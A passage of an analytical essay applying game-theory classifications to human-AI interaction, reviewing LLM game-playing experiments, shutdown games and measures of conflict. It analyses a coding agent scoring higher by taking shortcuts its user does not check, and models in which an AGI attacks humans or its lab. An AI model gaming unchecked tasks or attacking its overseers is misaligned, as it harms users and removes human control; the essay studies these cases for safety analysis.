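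Repetition widens the difference between recoverable and irreversible harm. An agent that wastes an hour on one task in a thousand wastes about an hour over a thousand tasks, and the user can make up the time. If the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an irreversible disaster on each task, its chance of completing a thousand tasks without one is 37 per cent. A payoff table for a single task has the same ranks in both cases.

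### Writing caution into the ranking

A defender of ranks could reply that people who fear a disaster enough can include that fear in their ranking. DeCanio's strongly risk-averse human shuts the AI down. If running even an apparently benign AI carries some risk of extinction, this person can rank both outcomes of shutting it down above both outcomes of running it. This makes shutting down a dominant action without anyone having to put a number on extinction.

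This works because each rank already takes account of the risk in its cell. But the ranking holds only for that level of risk. Someone who would run the AI at a risk of one in a billion but not at one in a thousand has to rank the outcomes again when new evidence changes their estimate of the risk. To work out the level of risk between those figures at which the ranking should change, they need to know the sizes of the payoffs.

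A person who would accept no risk avoids this problem. Lexicographic utilities represent this preference by ranking requirements in strict order, so that a lower one matters only when the options are equal on every higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* applies them to an agent that should obey a command to shut down. Suppose obeying earns the agent a bonus of 15 and each finished task is worth 10. The bonus outweighs one task but not two, and enough tasks would outweigh any fixed bonus. If obeying instead ranks strictly above finishing tasks, the agent obeys however many tasks are waiting. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits Nayebi with a related design that, unlike the off-switch game, does not require the agent to be uncertain about human preferences.

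Strict priority suits a shutdown command because the command is clear and people can prepare for its consequences, for example by having a pilot ready when an autopilot switches off. It suits the rule "do not kill" much less well, because every car journey has some chance of killing someone. A robot that took the rule literally might refuse to drive to get coffee.

Some current models already treat certain limits as absolute. When Mikaelson and colleagues described a definite consequence of a bad result, such as a bridge closing or a bank being seized, these models kept avoiding the risk however the team reworded the question. They chose less consistently when the bad result was only a lower number, such as less revenue.

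An extremely cautious player can therefore choose using ranks alone if at least one option is certain to avoid the disaster. If every option carries some risk, a player who gives avoiding disaster strict priority must choose the one with the lowest risk, however small the difference and whatever else is lost. The choice also depends on which disaster the player ranks last. Forethought warns that a highly risk-averse AI that cared only about human welfare might drive humanity extinct to rule out a tiny chance of an even worse future.

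## Whether the class predicts what people and AI systems do

Rapoport and Guyer's rules give every game a natural outcome, so one test of their classes is how often players reach it. This depends partly on who is playing, so results for two people cannot be assumed to hold for two AI models, or for a person and an AI.

### People playing people

The natural outcome is a prediction for a game played once, which Guyer and Rapoport studied in 1972. It should be most reliable in the absolutely stable games, where both players want the same outcome most. In Hi-Lo, two people win a large prize if both choose High, a small prize if both choose Low, and nothing if they choose differently. In experiments, more than 96 per cent of players coordinate on High. Stag Hunt belongs to the same class, but in an experiment by Dal Bó and colleagues, how often students chose stag depended heavily on the payoffs.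 One difference is that hunting hare is safe, whereas a player who chooses Low in Hi-Lo wins nothing unless the other player chooses it too.

In the 36 games where only one player has a dominant action, the natural outcome results when the other player notices that action and makes the best reply to it. If players instead look only at their own payoffs and treat the other's two actions as equally likely, they still always reach the natural outcome in six of these games and never reach it in another six. In the remaining 24, it depends on the sizes of the payoffs.

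In Supervise or Delegate, for example, such a user always supervises, because delegating is better only if the agent is more likely than not to ask. Supervising happens to be the best reply to an agent that proceeds without asking, but the user would still supervise if asking were the agent's dominant action, even though delegating would then be better. In Run or Shut Down, such a human would run a hostile AI if running a benign one would bring large gains and running a hostile one seemed only slightly worse than shutting it down.

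Leland and Schneider (2018), in *A theory of focal points in 2x2 games*, propose a theory of when players consider only their own payoffs and when they also consider the other player's. According to the theory, people playing once are likely to reach an equilibrium in some games, but in others most will not. They tested these predictions in experiments.

Experimenters choose the amounts of money, but the class depends on the players' preferences. Someone who would feel bad about taking money from a cooperative partner may rank joint cooperation first, and is then not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. The description of a game matters too. *Strategic behavior of large language models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2024) cites experiments in which people chose differently depending on whether the same game was presented as a Wall Street venture or a community endeavour.

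### Older models across the families

The widest comparison of AI models is *Playing repeated games with large language models*, in which five models played one another for ten rounds per game. The prompts gave only the payoffs. According to the 2023 preprint, the team called the two options F and J so that their names would not influence the choice. The games fall into families with the same names as Bruns's. A model scores 1 if it got its favourite outcome in every round.

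| Family | Mean of the five models | GPT-4 | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Win-win** | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| **Prisoner's Dilemma type** | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| **Unfair** | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| **Cyclic** | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.63 |
| **Biased** | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| **Second-best** | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.47 |

The family clearly makes a difference, but part of that difference comes from the scoring. If the payoffs are the ranks 1 to 4, two players who reach the equilibrium of a second-best game get 3 each, which scores only 0.75. GPT-4's 0.76 in this family is its lowest score, but it is about what the family name would lead us to expect. The family name predicted very little for Llama 2, which scored between 0.63 and 0.64 in the biased, cyclic and unfair families, close to the 0.625 average that random choices by both players would give in any strict game.

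A high score also does not show which outcome the players reached. In a standard Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-4 did well largely by defecting. When a partner defected once and then cooperated in every later round, GPT-4 never cooperated again. It became more forgiving when told that the other player sometimes made mistakes, although the payoffs had not changed.

GPT-4 had more trouble with Bach or Stravinsky, where both players want to match but each prefers a different option. People often solve this game by taking turns. Against a partner programmed to take turns, GPT-4 kept choosing its preferred option, so the two matched only half the time. By the fifth round it could correctly predict the partner's next move, but it did not use the prediction. Asking it to state a prediction before choosing improved its coordination. The class therefore identified a difficult game, but a small change to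 the prompt made it easier.

Lorè and Heydari compared how much the game and the setting influenced the choices of three language models. They combined four games with five settings, such as a business meeting, an international negotiation and a chat between friends, and ran each combination 300 times per model. The setting mattered more than the game for GPT-3.5, the game mattered more for GPT-4, and the two were closer in importance for LLaMa-2. All three models cooperated more when the other player was a friend.

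GPT-4 mostly cooperated in Stag Hunt and in Prisoner's Delight, a game where cooperation is dominant, and mostly defected in Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. This matches a division in the 1966 taxonomy, which classes the first two games as absolutely stable but not the last two. However, GPT-4 hardly distinguished between the games within each pair, so it treated Chicken much like a Prisoner's Dilemma even though mutual defection is the worst outcome for both players in Chicken.

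### High-stakes stories

*GT-HarmBench* tested 15 newer models on the 1,535 scenarios that GPT-5.1 had written from a list of AI risks. Each model played both sides of every scenario, seeing one side's story at a time. A pair of choices counts as a success if it produces the highest total payoff. Adding payoffs assumes that the two players' scales are comparable, but the same outcome is also best by two other measures of welfare in 90 per cent of scenarios.

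| Game | Mean success rate | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 47% | 2% | 98% |
| **Bach or Stravinsky** | 47% | 23% | 68% |
| **Stag Hunt** | 57% | 20% | 85% |
| **Chicken** | 77% | 36% | 92% |
| **Coordination** | 80% | 50% | 92% |
| **No Conflict** | 100% | 96% | 100% |

The overall success rate is 61 per cent. This figure depends on the mix of scenarios, almost a third of which are Prisoner's Dilemmas. If every game counted equally, it would be 68 per cent.

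These results give mixed support to the natural outcome as a prediction. The models reached it almost every time in No Conflict and about three quarters of the time in Chicken, where the natural outcome is for both players to swerve. Stag Hunt is absolutely stable, like No Conflict, but both models chose stag in just 57 per cent of scenarios. The prediction was least accurate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both models defected in only 32 per cent of scenarios.

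Rates in the Prisoner's Dilemma differ much more between models than the average rates differ between the six games. Grok 4.1 Fast almost never cooperated with itself, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost always did. As a rough comparison, the type of game accounts for about half of the variance in the 90 published success rates (one for each model in each game), and the model accounts for about a sixth. The remaining third reflects how particular models respond to particular games. For example, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 18 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas but 85 per cent of Stag Hunts.

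Including No Conflict raises the share of variance due to the game, because it was meant as a check that nearly every model was expected to pass. Without it, the game accounts for about a third of the variance, the model for just over a quarter, and particular combinations of game and model for 40 per cent. Other games or models would give other shares, but in this set, predicting a success rate requires knowing the model as well as the game.

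Chance explains little of the spread. When the team ran 13 of the models five times on a sample of scenarios, 92 per cent of the answers matched the most common one for that scenario. More capable models did not consistently do better, so a general ability score would not be a good substitute for testing the model itself. The rates describe an earlier generation of models, since newer ones have appeared and two of the original 15, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro, are no longer available.

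Success also depends on the partner. The models didn't know whom they were playing, so the team could calculate the results of mixed pairs from the same answers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate was 44 percentage points lower with the other models than with itself, because many of them defected. In Bach or Stravinsky, mixing models raised success by an average of 6 percentage points. Two copies of one model often insist on their own favourites, and a mixed pair is more likely to include a model that gives way.

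### Taking away the story

When the team kept the story but added the payoffs as numbers, the rate of equilibrium play in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken rose by 7.7 percentage points on average, and the rate of the best joint outcome fell by 10.6. Some models, including Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, hardly changed, while several others became 15 to 30 points less successful.

Removing the story altogether had a much larger effect. When the prompt contained only payoffs and the labels "Action A" and "Action B", both players defected in 91 per cent of Prisoner's Dilemmas. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate of joint cooperation fell from 98 per cent to zero. Of the 14 models in this test, only GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B still cooperated with copies of themselves at a noticeable rate. Most of the models in Kundu and colleagues' experiment, some of them newer, also defected when the prompt did not mention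 similarity.

The class predicts behaviour in the Prisoner's Dilemma well when a model is given only the payoffs. Removing the stories did not make it as reliable in Stag Hunt, where the rate at which both sides chose stag ranged from 1 per cent for Llama 3.2 3B to 92 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. This fits the difference between the games, since a player's best choice depends on what they expect the other player to do in Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

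The game's label is based on a minister's or a company's payoffs, but the models may have ranked the outcomes differently, which could explain why the stories made so many of them cooperate. In the scenario about autonomous weapons, the minister most wants to build them while the rival holds back. A model giving advice may put more weight on the people those weapons could kill. It would then cooperate because of that different ranking, rather than because it misunderstood the game.

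The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. In four models whose reasoning the team analysed, arguments about total welfare were 21 percentage points more common when the joint outcome was the best one, and arguments about maximising one's own payoff were 27 points less common. A language model classified the arguments, though it agreed fairly well with two human experts on a sample. This does not show that the reasoning caused the choices, since a model might have written it to fit an answer it was already likely to give.

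Superficial details also had an effect. In Coordination, many models picked the first option listed. Shuffling the order of the options lowered the success rate by 10.5 points on average.

### Where the class is more useful

*GT-HarmBench* also tested ways to improve six models' outcomes by adding a few sentences to each scenario. A recommendation from a trusted mediator worked best, raising the success rate by 31 percentage points. Telling the models that the other side had signed a contract to take the cooperative action raised it by only 3 points on average. The mediator recommended the cooperative action, so the larger gain shows that these models tend to follow such advice, but not that a mediator could work out what to recommend in a real dispute.

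In Chicken, the contracts raised the share of scenarios ending in a crash from 6 to 38 per cent. Each side was told that the other had committed to swerving, and the models often responded by driving on. A non-binding message with the same content raised the share to 26 per cent.

The structure of the games explains this danger. A player who is assured that the other will cooperate has a reason to drive on in Chicken but to hunt stag in Stag Hunt. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the assurance should make no difference. The class could therefore help someone choose a safety measure even if it is a poor guide to how often a given model cooperates. In Chicken, for example, a commitment should bind only one driver, or both drivers should know that both are bound.

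### People playing algorithms

In *Cooperating with Machines*, Crandall, Oudah and colleagues (2017) compared 25 algorithms across the periodic table of two-by-two games. The algorithms ranged from simple rules, such as repeating an action that has just worked, to programs that learn. Only S++ was among the best on all six of the team's measures and at every length of game. It switches between ready-made strategies when the current one earns less than a target, which it keeps adjusting to its results.

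S++ did well against other algorithms in every class, but people and S++ often failed to cooperate. Pairs of people failed at least as often. The team then gave the algorithm messages for proposing plans, making threats and responding to proposals, and called the new version S#. In the final experiment, 66 people played Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and a game called Alternator, without knowing whether their partner was a person or S#. Being able to send messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#.

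Pairs of S# did better than pairs of people. Many people stopped cooperating after they had started, which usually left them with less money or fewer points in the end, and a sizeable number broke their promises. The team estimated that pairs of people would have done almost as well as pairs of S# if they had kept cooperating and kept their promises. Everyone played for the same payoffs, so these differences come from the players and whether they could communicate.

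### People playing language models

The most detailed recent experiment covers only one class, the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 234 people play a repeated version for money, with either GPT-5.2 or another person. The payoffs were T=37, R=30, P=17 and S=0, and each round had an 80 per cent chance of being followed by another round. By the formula for repeated play, cooperation is possible if that chance is at least 7/20, or 35 per cent, so the conditions favoured cooperation.

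Each person played seven series of rounds. Depending on the session, they could not communicate with the AI, chatted with it before each series, or chatted with it before every round.

| Partner and communication | Rounds in which the person cooperated | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2, no chat** | 49% | 45% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before each series** | 84% | 81% |
| **GPT-5.2, chat before every round** | 85% | 83% |
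| **Another person, chat before every round** | About 77% | 69% |

A single conversation raised people's cooperation by 35 percentage points without changing the payoffs. Further conversations added almost nothing. Anwar and Georgalos suggest this is because GPT-5.2 was predictable: it nearly always began by cooperating and rarely defected first, so later conversations had little lost cooperation to restore.

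The label "Prisoner's Dilemma" doesn't distinguish a game played once from a repeated one, and the same model can behave very differently in the two. In *GT-HarmBench*, GPT-5.2 never cooperated with itself when it saw only the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma played once. In the laboratory, where the game was repeated, it cooperated in the first round of at least 98 per cent of series, even without a chat. The prompts differed in other ways too, but repetition is an obvious reason for the difference.

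GPT-5.2 may have cooperated without applying the formula for repeated play. In an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues (2023), which Anwar and Georgalos describe, two copies of the older GPT-3.5 cooperated at high rates, but these rates barely changed with the chance of another round or the reward for cooperating. The formula's threshold depends on both quantities, so it is a poor guide to how a player that doesn't respond to them will behave.

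People used different strategies with an AI than with another person. Anwar and Georgalos estimated which simple strategies best fitted each group's choices. When people chatted before every round, about 40 per cent of those playing another person fitted tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, but nobody playing the AI did. About 40 per cent of those playing the AI cooperated whatever their partner did, compared with 15 per cent of those playing a person. The estimates are uncertain because most pairs cooperated throughout, so most players had no defection to retaliate against.

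The comparison between partners also has weaknesses. People had 120 seconds to chat with the AI but 40 seconds to chat with another person, and the two groups played at different universities. By the last three series, the difference in people's cooperation was no longer statistically clear. These problems are less of a concern for the effect of a first conversation with the AI because that effect is so large, although the sessions without chat also took place at the other university.

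### Do people exploit cooperative machines?

Earlier research suggested that people would cooperate less with an AI than with a person. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found that, in games played once without communication, people expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Anwar and Georgalos summarise this result and three studies from 2025 that also found that people cooperated less when they knew they were facing an AI.

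This pattern is sometimes called the machine penalty. It can affect who benefits, because an AI that always cooperates could leave its human partner with the best outcome and itself, or whoever it acts for, with the worst. A developer who expected this might have a reason to make the AI less trusting.

Anwar and Georgalos found no machine penalty when people could talk to the AI. In their experiment, no people played each other without chat, so we can't tell whether talking removed a penalty or there would have been none in this repeated game anyway. Their result is consistent with Crandall and colleagues' finding that messages raised cooperation with a machine to the level between people, although the people in that experiment did not know whether they were playing a person or a machine.

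People nearly always kept their promises to cooperate, but when a partner defected, they carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. An AI trained on people's behaviour might learn that people often don't carry out their threats, which would weaken a user's position in a threat-vulnerable game.

Studies of other games and models provide some evidence. *Playing repeated games with large language models* also paired people with GPT-4. Having GPT-4 predict the person's move before choosing its own increased joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and improved coordination in Bach or Stravinsky. It also made people more likely to think they were playing another person. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani, 2025) adds little. It compared people and models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but it included only ten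 people and gives conflicting accounts of whether people or models adapted faster when the opponent changed strategy.

### Classes with little human-AI evidence

Most of the experiments with people and AI use the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is the only game in its class, so even a very reliable result would not show how people and AI behave in the other nine. Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky have received some attention. Crandall and colleagues chose their games to represent different parts of the periodic table, but people played only five of them across three studies, and the team left testing more to future work.

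The largest gap concerns the 66 asymmetric games, which include the examples in which a user supervises an agent, reads its reports, checks its repairs or decides whether to shut it down. *GT-HarmBench* omits these games. *Playing repeated games with large language models* includes many of them, but its models play only other models, and its scores average over both positions, so they do not show whether the supervisor or the agent does better. Its game counts also imply that it omits the eight games that Bruns calls sad, including the version of Trust/Check whose ranks describe an agent's own choices.

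An experiment on Trust/Check could show whether users and agents move around the cycle that the class describes. It would need an agent that actually gets a higher score from a shortcut the user accepts, because a model playing a character in a story may not share the character's payoffs. It would also need many rounds, since both sides may change their behaviour. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* reports that Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2013) allowed for people switching between several types of behaviour when they matched an algorithm against people in simple games.

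## What to report beside the label

Until someone runs experiments on games such as Trust/Check, an analyst cannot tell from the class alone how a user and an agent will behave. The class is more useful alongside a few numbers that measure how easily it could change and how far the players' interests conflict.

### How close the game is to another class

A game's class can depend on a small difference between two payoffs. To check, the analyst can try each of the six payoff swaps and work out how far a payoff would have to move to produce it.

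This requires knowing the sizes of the payoffs. Suppose the user in Trust/Check counts minutes lost. The user loses none by trusting a sound repair, 10 by checking one, 60 by catching a shortcut and 600 by missing one. The AI's training score is 100 if the user accepts a shortcut, 95 if the user accepts careful work unchecked, 80 if the user checks careful work and 20 if the user rejects a shortcut. The percentages below divide each change by the gap between that player's best and worst outcomes, so they do not depend on the units.

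| Ranks swapped | What would have to happen | Change needed | New class |
|---|---|---|---|
| **User: 4 and 3** | Checking sound work costs nothing | 10 minutes (2%) | Threat-vulnerable |
| **User: 3 and 2** | Checking sound work takes longer than catching a shortcut | 50 minutes (8%) | Still cyclic |
| **User: 2 and 1** | Checks miss most shortcuts | 540 minutes (90%) | Unstable |
| **AI: 4 and 3** | Careful work that the user trusts scores more than an accepted shortcut | 5 points (6%) | Absolutely stable |
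| **AI: 3 and 2** | Careful work scores more if the user checks it | 15 points (19%) | Still cyclic |
| **AI: 2 and 1** | A rejected shortcut scores more than careful work that the user checks | 60 points (75%) | None of the ten (Run or Shut Down) |

If the ranks were used as payoffs, all six changes would look equally large, at a third of the player's range. Measured in minutes and points, the most harmful swap, which leads to Run or Shut Down, requires a large change, while the most helpful one requires a change of only 5 points. If those points come from the time a shortcut saves, a developer could eliminate that difference by no longer penalising slow work, and reverse it by auditing some of the repairs that users accept.

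A small gap matters only if something could plausibly close it. The user's smallest gap is the 10 minutes that a check takes, and it disappears only if checking takes no time, perhaps because an automatic test does it. Even if a gap is large, the analyst should report both classes when the estimate behind it could easily be wrong by more than the gap.

The same test works for Attack or Ignore, Salib and Goldstein's Prisoner's Dilemma between humans and AIs. The smallest gap between its payoffs is the 1,000 that separates mutual attack from defeat. If mutual attack became worse than defeat for one side, that side would do better to give in, and the other would get its favourite outcome. Turning the game into a Stag Hunt would take a larger change, because both sides would have to gain more than 2,000 from peace or lose more than 2,000 from attacking.

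### A label describes one moment

Payoffs also change over time. *Navigating the Topology of 2x2 Games* suggests charting how one game changes into another to help design institutions, and the extended versions of Salib and Goldstein's model show why this would be useful for AI.

In one version, which assumes moderate economic integration, an AGI runs supply chains and balances the electricity grid, while people still operate the power plants and data centres. Each side gets 3,500 if neither attacks and 500 if both do. If only one side attacks, the other gets nothing. Humans get 3,000 as the sole attacker, and the AGI gets 4,000.

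The only change in the rankings from the original game is that humans now rank peace first and a successful attack second. Attacking is still the AGI's dominant action, and humans who realise this will attack too, so mutual attack remains the only equilibrium. Each side now gets 500 from it instead of 1,000, because the war destroys things that both have come to rely on. In this model, therefore, closer ties that don't change the AGI's ranking raise the value of peace without making it more likely.

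The table below shows, for each version, how much each side gains by keeping the peace instead of attacking when the other side ignores it. In every version, each side does better to attack if the other attacks, so the signs of these two numbers determine the game.

| Version | Human side | AGI | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No integration** | −2,000 | −2,000 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| **Moderate integration** | +500 | −500 | Run or Shut Down |
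| **Deep integration** | +2,000 | +1,000 | Stag Hunt |
| **AGI and its lab, early stage** | +2,000 | +2,500 | Stag Hunt |
| **AGI and its lab, later stage** | +2,000 | −1,000 | Run or Shut Down |
| **AGI and a state's security services** | +2,000 | +1,700 | Stag Hunt |

Moderate integration is close to the borders with two other games. If the AGI valued peace just over 500 more, the game would be a Stag Hunt, with a peaceful equilibrium. If humans valued a successful attack just over 500 more, it would be a Prisoner's Dilemma again.

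The two versions with a lab follow one relationship over time. At first the AGI depends on its lab, and the lab also has a reason for restraint because shutting down its AGI could let a rival overtake it. Later the AGI has spread to other systems and found other partners, and attacking a lab that ignores it gives the AGI a payoff of 5,000, compared with 4,000 from peace. Mutual attack is then the only equilibrium.

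The lab's own ranking has not changed, so a lab that reviewed only its own interests would keep its original label, "absolutely stable", after the peaceful equilibrium had gone. An assessment therefore needs a date and a list of events that would require a new assessment, such as the agent gaining its own source of computing power. The payoffs in these models are illustrative, so we cannot use them to predict when a real AGI would cross the border.

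### Splitting a game into shared and opposed interests

Any two-player game is the sum of two simpler ones. In one, the players always get the same payoff, so they have every reason to cooperate. In the other, one player's gain is the other's loss. The shared part of an outcome is half the sum of the two payoffs, and the opposed part is half the difference. For example, if humans attack and AIs ignore them, the humans get 5,000 and the AIs get 0. This is the same as each side getting 2,500 and the AIs then transferring 2,500 to the humans.

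| Outcome (human, AI) | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignore, Ignore** | 3,000, 3,000 | 3,000, 3,000 | 0, 0 |
| **Attack, Ignore** | 5,000, 0 | 2,500, 2,500 | 2,500, −2,500 |
| **Ignore, Attack** | 0, 5,000 | 2,500, 2,500 | −2,500, 2,500 |
| **Attack, Attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 0 |

Humans who attack peaceful AIs lose 500 in the shared part of the game and gain 2,500 at the AIs' expense in the opposed part. Their net gain of 2,000, four fifths of what they take from the AIs, is the temptation to attack in this Prisoner's Dilemma.

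Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, use the split to work out what two players should each receive if they can sign a binding agreement and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. One earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. The beach is the dominant choice for both, so they earn $300 and $100. Their combined earnings would be highest, at $680, if the $3 vendor went to the beach and the $1 vendor went to the airport.

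A player's cooperative-competitive value, or coco value, is the best payoff in the shared part plus the amount the player can secure in the opposed part, played as a separate game. The best shared payoff is $340 for each vendor. In the opposed part, the $3 vendor can secure $100 at the other's expense, so the coco values are $440 and $240. To reach these values, the $3 vendor takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the other vendor $160. Both are then $140 better off than if they had competed.

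Kalai and Kalai show that the coco value is the only solution that meets five conditions, including that the players get the largest possible total and that an extra option never reduces a player's share. In Attack or Ignore, the opposed part is worth nothing to either side because the game is symmetric, so the coco value is 3,000 each. Mutual attack gives each side 1,000, which is 2,000 less than each would get with an enforceable agreement. Readers can tell from the label "Prisoner's Dilemma" that there is such a loss, but not how large it is.

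The coco value gives more to a player that would do better in a conflict. In the version with a state, mutual attack leaves the state with 1,000 and the AGI with 700. If these payoffs were money, the state's coco value would be 3,650 and the AGI's 3,350, because the state would end a war with 300 more than the AGI. If the AGI became better at fighting, its coco value would rise. That may be a realistic account of bargaining, but many people would not call it fair.

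*Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) presents the coco value mainly as a recommendation for an arbitrator, not as a description of how people behave. The method covers only two players and assumes they care about the average amount of money they receive and not about risk. It also requires both payoffs to be in the same unit. If we stated the AIs' payoffs in Attack or Ignore in a unit a tenth of the size, peace would be worth 3,000 to humans and 30,000 to AIs, and the opposed part of peace would rise from 0 to 13,500, although the situation would be the same. We can't calculate a coco value for Trust/Check because minutes and training points have no exchange rate.

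In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood normalise payoffs before comparing what a person wants with what that person's AI agent wants, so that differences in units don't affect the comparison. They shift each set of payoffs by a constant and divide it by a measure of its size. They study several people who each send an agent to act for them, and distinguish an agent's failure to do what its own user wants from the agents' failure to work well together.

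In their example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway, worth 6 to each, and a seafront road, worth 2. If both take the same route, each loses 3 on the motorway or 2 on the seafront. They can average at most 4, by taking different routes. If each could have the motorway to itself, the average would be 6. The difference of 2 measures a conflict that skill cannot remove. In Attack or Ignore, the corresponding averages are 3,000 and 5,000.

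### Correlation between the players' payoffs

A simpler measure of conflict is the correlation between the two players' payoffs across the four outcomes. Zizzo (2004), in *Positive Harmony Transformations and Equilibrium Selection in Two-Player Games*, calls this correlation "game harmony". It is 1 if the players' payoffs always rise and fall together and −1 if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Changing the unit or zero point of either player's payoffs doesn't affect it, so we can calculate it even when one player's payoffs are in minutes and the other's are in training points.

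In Attack or Ignore, the correlation between the two players' payoffs is −0.69. If R were 4,900 instead of 3,000 and P were 100 instead of 1,000, the game would still be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the correlation would be −0.04, and a player would gain only 100 by attacking, whatever the other did. The correlation between payoff ranks is −0.8 in both games.

Zizzo also asks what happens if each player gives some weight to the other's payoff. With a weight α, a player's payoff becomes its own original payoff plus α times the other's. Ignoring a peaceful opponent is then at least as good as attacking it if

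R + αR ≥ T + αS,

or α ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). In Attack or Ignore, α has to be at least 0.67. In the milder version, 0.02 is enough. At weights between 0.25 and 0.67, Attack or Ignore is a game of Chicken, because a player who cares that much about an attacker would rather not fight back.

If only the AIs care about the other side, a weight above 0.25 stops them from fighting back, but attacking is still the humans' dominant action. Humans then get 5,000 and the AIs' original payoff is 0. The weight that makes the AIs harmless is therefore much lower than the weight needed for peace on both sides. Like the coco value, these weights make sense only if the two sides' payoffs are in comparable units.

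Some evidence suggests that harmony predicts behaviour. Zizzo reports that it explains about 80 per cent of the variation in how people played the Prisoner's Dilemma in experiments that Rapoport and Albert Chammah published in 1965. In Zizzo and Tan's *Perceived harmony, similarity and cooperation in 2 x 2 games*, under certain conditions, simple measures of this kind explained around half of the variation in average cooperation rates across several games played in Oxford and Frankfurt an der Oder. All the players were people, so the results may not carry over to AI agents.

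A correlation near zero doesn't mean that a bad outcome is less harmful. In the milder Prisoner's Dilemma, two players who follow their own interest still both attack, and get 100 each instead of 1,000. Like the number of Pareto-efficient outcomes, the correlation also stays the same if we swap the payoffs for peace and mutual attack, which turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Deadlock. The correlation gives all four outcomes the same weight, including those that no sensible player would help to bring about.

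The correlation also depends on how the analyst lists the actions. Splitting the human attack into "shut down" and "retrain", with the same payoffs for both, changes the correlation in Attack or Ignore from −0.69 to −0.66. The correlation does not change with the units because it puts both players' payoffs on a standard scale, so it does not measure whether a person and an AI have equally much at stake.

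### Classifications that keep more information

Some later classifications recover part of what the ranks leave out. Böörs, Wängberg and colleagues apply the split into shared and opposed interests to symmetric games in *Classification by decomposition* (2021). They say the fuller taxonomy Rapoport, Guyer and Gordon published in the 1970s has strong experimental support, but object that it relies on many separate properties instead of one simple principle.

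Their own scheme needs three numbers:

c₁ = (T + S)/2 − R, c₂ = P − (T + S)/2, z = (T − S)/2.

The numbers c₁ and c₂ describe the shared part of the game. c₁ is the change in the shared payoff when one of two cooperating players defects, and c₂ is the further change when the other defects too. z is what a player gains in the opposed part by defecting. The ratios c₁/z and c₂/z are the game's coordinates on a map, where Böörs and colleagues mark out 24 regions.

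Attack or Ignore is at (−0.2, −0.6) and the milder version is at (−0.96, −0.96). Defection stops being dominant when either coordinate falls below −1, so the milder version is almost out of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Prisoner's Dilemma covers four of the map's regions, and raising T to 50,000 moves the game to a different one, at (0.88, −0.96), because a positive first coordinate means that taking turns yields a higher payoff than steady cooperation. The map therefore recovers the strength of the temptation and the type of cooperation worth aiming for. Computer experiments with evolving strategies gave the regions some preliminary support. The scheme doesn't cover Trust/Check or any other asymmetric game.

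*Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* also covers asymmetric games, and keeps only what affects a player's best action. In Trust/Check, the user gains 10 minutes by trusting a careful agent and loses 540 by trusting one that takes a shortcut. Only the signs and ratio of these two numbers affect the user's choice, so one angle can represent them. A second angle represents the AI's side. Together, the two angles replace the eight payoffs and are enough to calculate each player's belief threshold.

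The angles leave out how much one player can hurt the other. Suppose an attack by AIs lowered humans' payoff by a further 100,000 whether or not humans attacked too. Humans' best action and angle would stay the same, but an AI attack would be far more disastrous for them. A coarser version of this scheme keeps only the signs and has 15 classes, most of which involve ties. The 78 strict games fall into four of them: both players have a dominant action, only one does, there are two equilibria, or the game is cyclic. This puts the Prisoner's Dilemma and Deadlock in the same class.

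*Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* instead represents a game as a graph. In a two-by-two game, each outcome is a point, and an arrow runs from one outcome to another if one player would gain by making that switch. The arrows in Trust/Check form a loop, while those in Stag Hunt end at two separate outcomes. The graph shows the route that players might take, which a list of equilibria omits.

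The researchers used statistics from these graphs to measure distances between the 144 ordinal games and sort them into seven groups. The groups depended on a setting for how strongly players favour better outcomes. With a lower setting, the cyclic games formed the same group as in Bruns's payoff families, and a pure coordination game was separate from Stag Hunt, although Bruns calls both win-win. The calculations used ranks as payoffs, so they don't recover the sizes of gains and losses. The method's main advantage is that it also works with more players and actions, so an analyst could, for example, add the developer to Trust/Check.

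### A record for Trust/Check

Any of these schemes still needs a short written record beside it. The record below uses the minutes and points from the swap table and assumes the user could fix the bug alone in 45 minutes.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Players** | One user and the current version of one coding agent; review after each update |
| **Source of the rankings** | User: estimated minutes lost. AI: training score, which may differ from what the model chooses and does not measure its welfare |
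| **Class** | Cyclic; the human decides whether to check |
| **Baseline and signs** | Baseline: the user fixes the bug alone. User: + if the agent is careful, − if it takes a shortcut. AI: no sign, because it has no score without a task |
| **Thresholds** | The user should trust if the chance of a shortcut is below 1.8%. The AI gains from a shortcut if the chance of a check is below 7.7% |
| **Shared interest** | Correlation of −0.39 |
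| **Worst outcome** | The user misses a hidden fault and loses 600 minutes; recoverable if the user keeps a backup |
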